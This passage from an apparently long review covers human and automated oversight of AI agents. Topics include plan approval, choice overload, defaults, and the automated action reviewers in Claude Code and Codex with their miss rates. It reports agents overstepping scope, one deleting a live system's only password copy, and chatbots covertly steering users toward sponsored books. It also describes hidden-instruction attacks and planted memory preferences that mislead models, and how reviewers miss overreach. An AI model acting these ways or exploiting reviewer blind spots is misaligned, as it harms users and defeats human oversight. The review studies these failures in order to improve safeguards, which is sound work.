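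With Waypoint, reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes in the normal mode. The developers made 83 separate requests and comments with Waypoint, compared with 54 in the normal mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and added or corrected required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. In seven of the 32 sessions, spread across both conditions, the developer made no requests or comments.

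The agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. Felder and colleagues also ran the agents 16 times with no plan. All 48 versions passed every test of the required behaviour, so on this measure neither the plan nor the developer's review made any difference. But the tests missed some faults. One version passed even though the agent had stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

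The clearer benefit was that developers could add things missing from the original request, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days. The agents carried out 31 of 33 such additions and other specific requests from the Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 from the normal plans. The numbers are small, and the two sets of requests were different. Used this way, reviewing a plan is more like answering a clarifying question than doing a safety check. Felder and colleagues planted no faults in the plans, so their study didn't measure how often developers would catch them.

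The developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an agent's programming work, distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (the checks they made) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). Waypoint increased the first two, but an experiment would need planted faults to measure the third.

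Longer reviews may also be hard to sustain. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply let plans through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

People still need to supervise an agent while it works, even after approving its plan. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that involved a plan, but those strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions to the same extent once they became visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise when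 their judgment was needed.

Manipulative websites make supervision harder. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people watch an agent on sites with designs such as pre-selected options, and let them take over whenever they wanted. The agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. Supervision helped avoid some of the traps, but it also narrowed people's attention and took more mental effort. A user who has carefully approved the London itinerary could still miss a pre-ticked box for travel insurance while watching the agent fill in the passenger's name.

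## Experiments on choosing from options and on letting a machine choose

When people pick from a list of options instead of approving one proposal, the choice may get harder as the list grows. In the best-known experiment on this, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams (*When Choice is Demotivating*, 2000). More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

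### When a longer menu makes things worse

Choice overload is the idea that extra options can leave people less satisfied with what they choose, or stop them choosing at all. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's responses vary), with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.12. A repeat of the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket found no overload either.

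The average conceals large effects in both directions. Some experiments tested the same products under an easier and a harder condition. In the table, a positive number means the longer menu made things worse, and a negative number means it helped.

| Product | Easier condition | Harder condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolates | People had an ideal in mind: −0.36 | They had none: 0.72 |
| Pencils | One feature to compare: −0.12 | Six features: 0.81 |
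| MP3 players | Four features: −0.28 | Nine features: 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |

These experiments were small, and the one on time pressure had only 21 people in each condition. But Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a similar pattern in 99 results from 7,202 people. Overload was more likely when the task was difficult, the options were hard to compare, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. After accounting for these conditions, Chernev and colleagues found a significant overall effect. The two meta-analyses are compatible, because the average can be near zero when longer menus help in some studies and hurt in others.

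The usual test may also miss overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that researchers normally check whether fewer people choose something from the larger set. In the jam study, about 12% of passing shoppers bought a jam when there were six. If people's tastes for different jams were independent, about 40% should have bought one when there were 24. A purchase rate of 20% would then be taken as proof that more choice helps, even though it was only half the expected rate. The 40% is too high because real tastes aren't independent (some people don't want jam at all), but a fair benchmark would still be above 12%.

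Dean and colleagues tested their method on a task designed to cause overload. Participants chose between sums of numbers written out in words, and could always keep a default option instead. They kept the default too often with 12 sums, and even with two they kept it more often than expected from their choices with one sum.

The largest field experiment, reported in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tracked real purchases among 1.6 million shoppers on a platform owned by the Chinese retailer Alibaba. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, each shopper had asked a seller about a product but not bought it within five minutes. They then received a message showing that product alone or with up to three similar ones. Purchases peaked at two products and fell with three or four.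 Up to 64% of the fall came from people not clicking on anything.

This is strong evidence about sales, but a shopper who bought nothing may have made the right decision. The shoppers also hadn't asked for the message, while someone who has asked an agent to find a hotel will probably look at the answer. In Yeung, Leung and colleagues' *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025), 652 people could choose a mental health exercise from a list of 1, 4 or 16, or decline. Offering several instead of one roughly tripled or quadrupled the odds that they would try one. People offered several were also more satisfied with their decision. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants with more anxiety symptoms benefited most from the list of 16.

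So no single menu length suits every decision. A traveller who wants the cheapest room within ten minutes' walk of Canary Wharf can handle 20 hotels, because only price and walking time matter. Someone comparing cancellation terms, neighbourhoods and breakfast arrangements during a meeting may struggle with four. Simplifying the task, for example by reducing the number of features, may not be enough either. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, which measured brain activity and eye movements, reports that making the decision easier did not reduce the problem. Asking the traveller what matters most addresses a different condition, unclear preferences, and can also shorten the menu.

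### How strongly a default steers people

Many menus have a default, an option that takes effect unless the person picks another. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. Columbia Business School gives the average effect of a default as 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if two options were otherwise equally popular, roughly 63% of people would choose one of them when it was preselected and 37% when the other was.

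The true average may be smaller, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish, which can make an average of published results too high. This publication bias is central to a dispute over nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues had found an average effect of 0.43 for nudges of all kinds. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and reduced the estimate to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive and gave no separate figure for defaults.

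Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction. About 91% of the results in the data are positive. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. Those may exist, but the data would look the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results alone, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. Leaving out the negative results raises the average, so a designer can't use this estimate to predict the effect of a new nudge.

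According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, the blog Data Colada criticised both Mertens and Maier for pooling such different studies. That criticism seems right for the question here, because studies of reminders and cafeteria portions provide little evidence about the effect of preselecting a hotel. Defaults probably do steer people, with an effect that varies by situation and is often below 0.65.

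*The Limits of Defaults* showed, in four experiments and a meta-analysis, that defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly, and little or no influence on people with more time. Users who are tired of an agent's questions answer quickly and pay little attention, so a preselected option is likely to influence them most at that point.

### The menu already contains part of the decision

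An agent can also steer the user through what it writes about each option. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
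| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score. It is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias scoring zero. Position made little difference in this experiment, but the chatbot's arguments nearly tripled the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce that share. The five language models used were about equally persuasive.

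Participants could keep their book or exchange it for one dollar, and about two-thirds took the dollar. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, which would have made them easier to persuade. A traveller with a firm budget might resist more. Still, many of the menus an agent presents involve choices the user hardly cares about, and a seller may care a lot which option the user picks.

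Even an honest agent influences the result by deciding what to list. Suppose an agent shows three of 100 available hotels. Cutting the list from 100 to three takes about five halvings, and cutting it from three to one takes about one and a half more. By this rough count, which is the author's illustration, the agent has made three-quarters of the decision before the user sees anything. Much of that work may be uncontroversial, such as removing hotels in the wrong part of London. But if the agent also dropped every hotel without a gym, it made a choice of taste that the user might have made differently. The user can correct this only if the agent states its criteria or shows at least one option that fails them.

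### Choosing not to choose

Some people would prefer not to see the three hotels. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends them in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). People have limited time and attention, and they may know that someone else would choose better, find the decision unpleasant, or not want responsibility for it. Sunstein argues that delegating a decision is itself a way of exercising freedom, and that it is paternalistic to insist that people choose when they have chosen not to. A user who writes "book any decent hotel near the office" has decided to delegate the choice, and an agent that replies with a list of hotels makes the user do the work they wanted to avoid.

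This argument applies only if the user delegated the decision, and some models too readily act as though the user had. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios that involved a personal choice. Two automated judges recorded whether each answer told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. At most 3% of answers did so when the assistant's memory contained neutral notes about the user. After the researchers planted a stored preference, the rate rose to 95% for DeepSeek, 80% for Gemini and 38% for GLM, but stayed at 5% or less for Luna and Haiku. Placing the preference in an email, a search result or a document had a similar effect, so someone other than the user could cause it. The user would see a confident recommendation without knowing why the alternatives were missing.

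An older objection to delegating applies even when the user wants to delegate. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop their judgment and preferences by making choices, as muscles develop through use. Someone who has never compared two neighbourhoods may not know whether they prefer quiet or a short walk. Sunstein accepts much of this, and recommends that people choose actively where learning matters, where their needs differ widely, or where they have reason to distrust whoever sets the default.

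Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Forgetting how to compare hotel prices would matter much less for most people, though it would matter more if they were expected to notice when the agent had chosen badly.

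### When the person has the last word

A common compromise is for the machine to recommend and the person to decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

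The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrules it in 15. If five of those changes fix a wrong answer and ten replace a right one with a wrong one, the pair gets 85 right. The person helps only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. This becomes harder as models improve, as it does when people edit an agent's plan.

The systems in that meta-analysis are now far out of date, but the problem has persisted with chatbots. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used other sources. Participants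 often gave the model incomplete information, a problem that better models could reduce by asking more clarifying questions. But even when the model mentioned the right condition, participants didn't reliably pick it from the short list of possibilities.

Accuracy alone may not reveal how a recommendation affects people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to judge texts without AI, with an AI recommendation in one of three forms, or with evidence and no recommendation. The researchers separately measured how well people distinguished the two kinds of text and how readily they answered yes. Two designs can produce the same number of right answers while one makes people say yes too often, which is the more expensive mistake when an agent is spending money.

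Letting the person make the final decision therefore makes most sense when they have information the machine lacks, such as whether they can tolerate a hotel next to a railway line, and less sense when they would only repeat the machine's price comparison less thoroughly.

### Agents that shop

If the user lets the agent choose, the choice should depend on the products and the user's wishes. Researchers can test this by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the agent buys a different product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) did so in a mock online shop, randomly varying each product's position on the page, price, ratings and labels.

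The agents had strong position biases, so moving an unchanged product to another place on the page could change how often they bought it. The favoured positions differed between providers and between versions of the same model. Agents also concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others, and a model update could change which products they chose. They favoured products that the shop endorsed and were less likely to buy those labelled as sponsored, whereas the book buyers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues mostly disregarded such labels. But sellers could still win a substantial share of the agents' purchases by making small changes to their product descriptions.

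A developer could test for position bias to decide when an agent should ask the user. The agent would make the same choice several times, with the options in a different order each time. If it always picked the same hotel, it could book that one, and if its pick kept changing, it could show the user the two or three hotels it had picked. This test wouldn't reveal a bias that is the same in every order, such as a bias toward a seller's wording.

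The order in which offers arrive can matter as well as their order on the page. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market where customers' agents searched for businesses, negotiated with the businesses' agents and paid. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality. Customers' agents tended to make worse purchases when shown more search results, since they contacted few of the additional businesses. Some of the weaker models also paid dishonest sellers that hid instructions in their messages.

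Both studies tested models from 2025, and the biases changed from version to version, so we can't infer a current model's bias from these results. In the meantime, telling the model to collect several offers before accepting one is a simple safeguard, although it takes some extra time.

Defaults can affect agents too. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models two economic games with a number from 0 to 30 already filled in. One version told the model it could change the number, while another presented it as the system's suggestion. According to the title, such differences in wording governed whether the models followed the default. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cautions that a bias found in a single text exchange may not carry over to a real website, where an agent also has to notice the preselected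 option on the screen and remember it over several steps.

An agent that avoided all these traps could still choose things that don't suit its user. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own choices with those that agents made for them, including more than 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts by 348 people. The agents shifted choices towards popular options, which made people's selections more alike. Giving the agent information about the person reduced this effect, but also narrowed the range of things it chose for them. A popular choice may be what the traveller wants in a hotel near Canary Wharf, but if an agent choosing books learns from its own earlier picks, its choices could gradually move away from what the reader would have chosen.

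## Tests of models that approve actions or decide when to ask

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, so it can check the three-hundredth action of a task as carefully as the first. It still makes mistakes, because it has to infer from a short request what the user would have allowed, and the request often leaves this unclear.

### How Claude Code's reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the setting in which a second model approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. Most actions never reach that model. The software first allows actions that use tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions that the user's standing rules permit. It ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything. It also allows edits to files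 inside the project folder, since programmers can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to the second model, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The reviewer first applies a quick filter that answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If the filter passes the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer determines whether the action runs.

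The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the reviewer did worse on overreach. The reviewer missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

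If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer without the results can't tell where that ID came from or whose job it is.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to confirmation prompts. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. When nobody was there to answer, the March version ended the session. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

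### Fewer interruptions or fewer misses

Anthropic tested the filter alone and the full process on actions from its own employees' sessions and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | Quick filter alone | Full process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

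The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overreach. The filter alone would stop about nine of them, plus 849 harmless actions, while the full process would stop about eight, plus 40 harmless ones. Using the filter alone would thus catch about one more bad action but block about 800 more harmless ones. The agent would usually only have to retry after a needless block, but three in a row would bring back the approval prompts.

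The 17% represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent to it. For example, an instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. An earlier approval of a similar action could lead to the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

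The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. To lift a block, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Saying only "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers only one action.

### Outside attacks and a new default

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

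Those figures combine attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had withheld. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. That would reduce a 12% miss rate to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

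Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside content could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, even without the reviewer, these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so this result is weak evidence that the reviewer helped. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automated reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Later in August, an outside researcher reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded in most of a small number of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

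By then auto mode was the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law.

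### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a comparable reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. For actions outside it, such as connecting to a website, Codex sends a request to the reviewer instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of an automatic reviewer with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times instead of three, which fits OpenAI's estimate that the reviewer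 makes stops roughly 200 times rarer.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Its false-alarm rate may not be exactly 0.9%, because users may have approved some requests they should have refused. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 83% for Anthropic's full process, because Anthropic's cases were real.

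OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer whose input includes the results of tool calls, which Anthropic removes. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything. The reviewer interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

OpenAI's reviewer also has to judge consent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The reviewer could therefore make the same typical mistake as Anthropic's.

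### A check without a guarantee

A fixed rule against sending files to outside addresses blocks every attempt, but a model's judgment doesn't guarantee that. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide such a guarantee, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Even without an attacker, a reviewer that catches 83% of overreaching actions has only about a 16% chance of catching ten in a row, if its mistakes are independent.

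Anthropic replies that the reviewer should be compared with what people actually do. Someone who would otherwise have switched off every prompt is much safer with the reviewer, but someone who reads each request carefully may be less safe. Paid testers in the company's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so few users can assume they are that careful.

This is a good argument against bringing back constant prompts. But Willison concludes from the remaining misses that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such restrictions also don't depend on a person staying attentive, though they limit what an agent can do, since one without a payment card can't book the hotel.

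The companies already combine both approaches. Claude Code's reviewer treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but the software may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users who need certainty to set a "never" rule. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When the request leaves out the rule

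The reviewers did much worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to maintain software systems, for example by cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the changes that went beyond what the benchmark allowed.

One reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer never checked. When the usual clean-up tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had much the same effect. Even among the 160 changes it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the allowed ones.

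In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of three coding agents. The agents' reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked allowed actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so the results did not reliably show that they could tell the two apart.

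Yang and colleagues traced most of these misses to what the requests left out. One user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user never mentioned ownership. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke was neither in the request nor in anything it had looked up. A reviewer couldn't have known such a rule, though a cautious one might still have blocked the action for lack of clear permission.

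The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Forbidden actions approved | Allowed actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, original request | 67% | 42% |
| Claude Code, scope stated | 8% | 2% |
| Codex, original request | 92% | 10% |
| Codex, scope stated | 20–26% | 3% |
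| Qwen Code, original request | 80% | 29% |
| Qwen Code, scope stated | 20% | 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both misses and false alarms, whereas Anthropic's second check had reduced one and increased the other. The sentence also changed what the agents tried to do, and none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 new runs with the scope stated. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

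Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 allowed actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134. More powerful models can't reliably infer a rule that nobody has stated, although OpenAI had found them better at judging what users intend.

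In a common test procedure with several models, stating the scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results reduced them to 2%. Adding the results without stating the scope didn't help. Tool results can help because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the reviewer therefore protects it from hidden instructions but makes some clear rules harder to apply.

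In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so these results show the best case. A user who forgot to mention ownership the first time might forget it again. The agent could ask, and the answer could prevent overreach. But auto mode, which removes most confirmation prompts, also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to its documentation.

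### Whether agents know when to ask

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who also ran the first AmPermBench test, measured how often agents ask. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, each in 32 versions that varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without confirmation prompts.

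| Agent software and model | Stopped with a question | Did only what was intended | Overstepped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

DeepSeek almost never asked. It completed the most tasks correctly, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first, but it also overstepped the most. When they acted, the five agents overstepped 56–68% of the time, by changing the wrong thing or by changing too much.

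Agents sensibly asked more often as the target became less clear. When the request identified one exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. But agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0%) as when the damage would be contained (65.5%). Under the working rule for confirmation prompts, a larger possible loss makes asking more worthwhile, but these agents largely ignored the size of the loss. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which branch the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't.

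The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user.

These were small or older models, and current ones may ask more sensibly. But the failure also happens with ordinary requests. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to clean up a folder of five files. Claude deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would have removed the obvious rubbish and asked about the rest. Claude would still have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

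Asking too much is harder to measure. Claude Code acted in only 65% of runs even when the target was exactly identified, but some of those requests were vague about the action, so its questions may have been needed. Nobody answered the questions either, so the benchmark can't show whether asking raised success. Yang and colleagues' reruns suggest that the right answer can help a great deal, as did earlier experiments by Gulati and colleagues, in which information helped most near the start of a task. In both studies, however, the researchers supplied the missing information, so the agent didn't have to find the right question.

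### Putting a price on questions

Ji and colleagues blame part of the guessing on training that rewards finished tasks. They recommend rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it is clear, with more caution before irreversible actions.

The rewards used in training affect whether an agent learns to ask or to guess. As an invented example, suppose four old branches match a request and the user wants one of them deleted. If training gives 1 point for deleting the right branch and nothing for any other outcome, including a question, guessing scores 0.25 on average and asking scores zero, so the agent learns to guess.

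Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a correct deletion, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question, which always gets a correct answer. If it has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, guessing is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the agent learns to ask. For a clearer request that it would get right 97% of the time, acting is worth 0.94, so it learns to act without asking. If there were no penalty for questions, asking would be worth 1, and the agent would learn to ask even about the clearer request.

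The penalty for a mistake should also depend on the damage it does. If the branch belongs to a live system and a wrong deletion loses 10 points, acting on the clearer request is worth only 0.67 points, so the agent should ask even though it is 97% sure. Training with the same penalty for every mistake would not teach an agent this difference, which the agents in the benchmark mostly missed.

### Predicting the user's answer

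Some questions may be unnecessary because the user has answered similar ones before. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. Their system predicted each person's decisions from that person's other answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

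The system could also decide only when it was confident and leave the rest to the user. It was right on 94.4% of the quarter of predictions it was most confident about, but if it decided only those, users would still have to answer about three-quarters of the requests.

The system was 66.9% accurate when it had no record of a person's decisions. Granting every request would have been right slightly more often, because participants had allowed 69% of them, but it would have overridden every refusal. The system overrode about 31% of refusals. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had the person's answers from one to four earlier scenarios.

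Accuracy was lower for some of the most sensitive data. The system was right 95.5% of the time about travel destinations, 71.4% about driving licence numbers and 59.1% about payment details. For the London trip, it could probably handle the destination but should ask about the card. Real decisions may be harder to predict, because the researchers tested only on answers that people had marked as "always" or "never".

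With a standing rule, the software doesn't have to predict what the user wants, but it still has to recognise which actions the rule covers. Yan tested this separately from the experiment on standing rules by having a model classify 100 unfamiliar tools from their names and descriptions. The model identified the main kind of action for 90% of them, but matched the complete set of human labels for only 69%. Many of the tools were ambiguous, so these rates may be lower than in ordinary use. The software asked the user when the model was unsure, but it could still apply the wrong rule if the model was confident and mistaken.

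*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer before acting. It keeps firm prohibitions separate from learned preferences, so no number of approvals can override a rule against editing a particular folder. For other actions, a statistical model estimates whether to ask, using features such as the size of the change, how much it could affect and the developer's earlier decisions. For example, the agent is less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer has approved five changes to it, and more likely to ask about a more important file after the developer has refused three. Hedwig then proceeds silently, proceeds and mentions the action in a summary, or stops to ask.

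Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 changes in total, using invented decisions from a cautious developer and a permissive one. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to see four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, with the same preferences written as instructions, asked about only two of the four. The permissive developer needed no questions, but Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none.

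Learning from approvals is risky if people approve changes without reading them. A tired developer who approves 50 changes in a row may teach the system that it can make such changes without asking, even though the approvals didn't reflect the developer's judgment. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it discount careless approvals, but a test with invented decisions can't show whether it does.

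## Observation of agents in everyday use

Usage records for Claude Code cover hundreds of thousands of people working on their own projects, far more than have taken part in any experiment on approving agents' actions. Like records of browser warnings, they show what people clicked but seldom whether it was the right choice. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

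### From approving to interrupting

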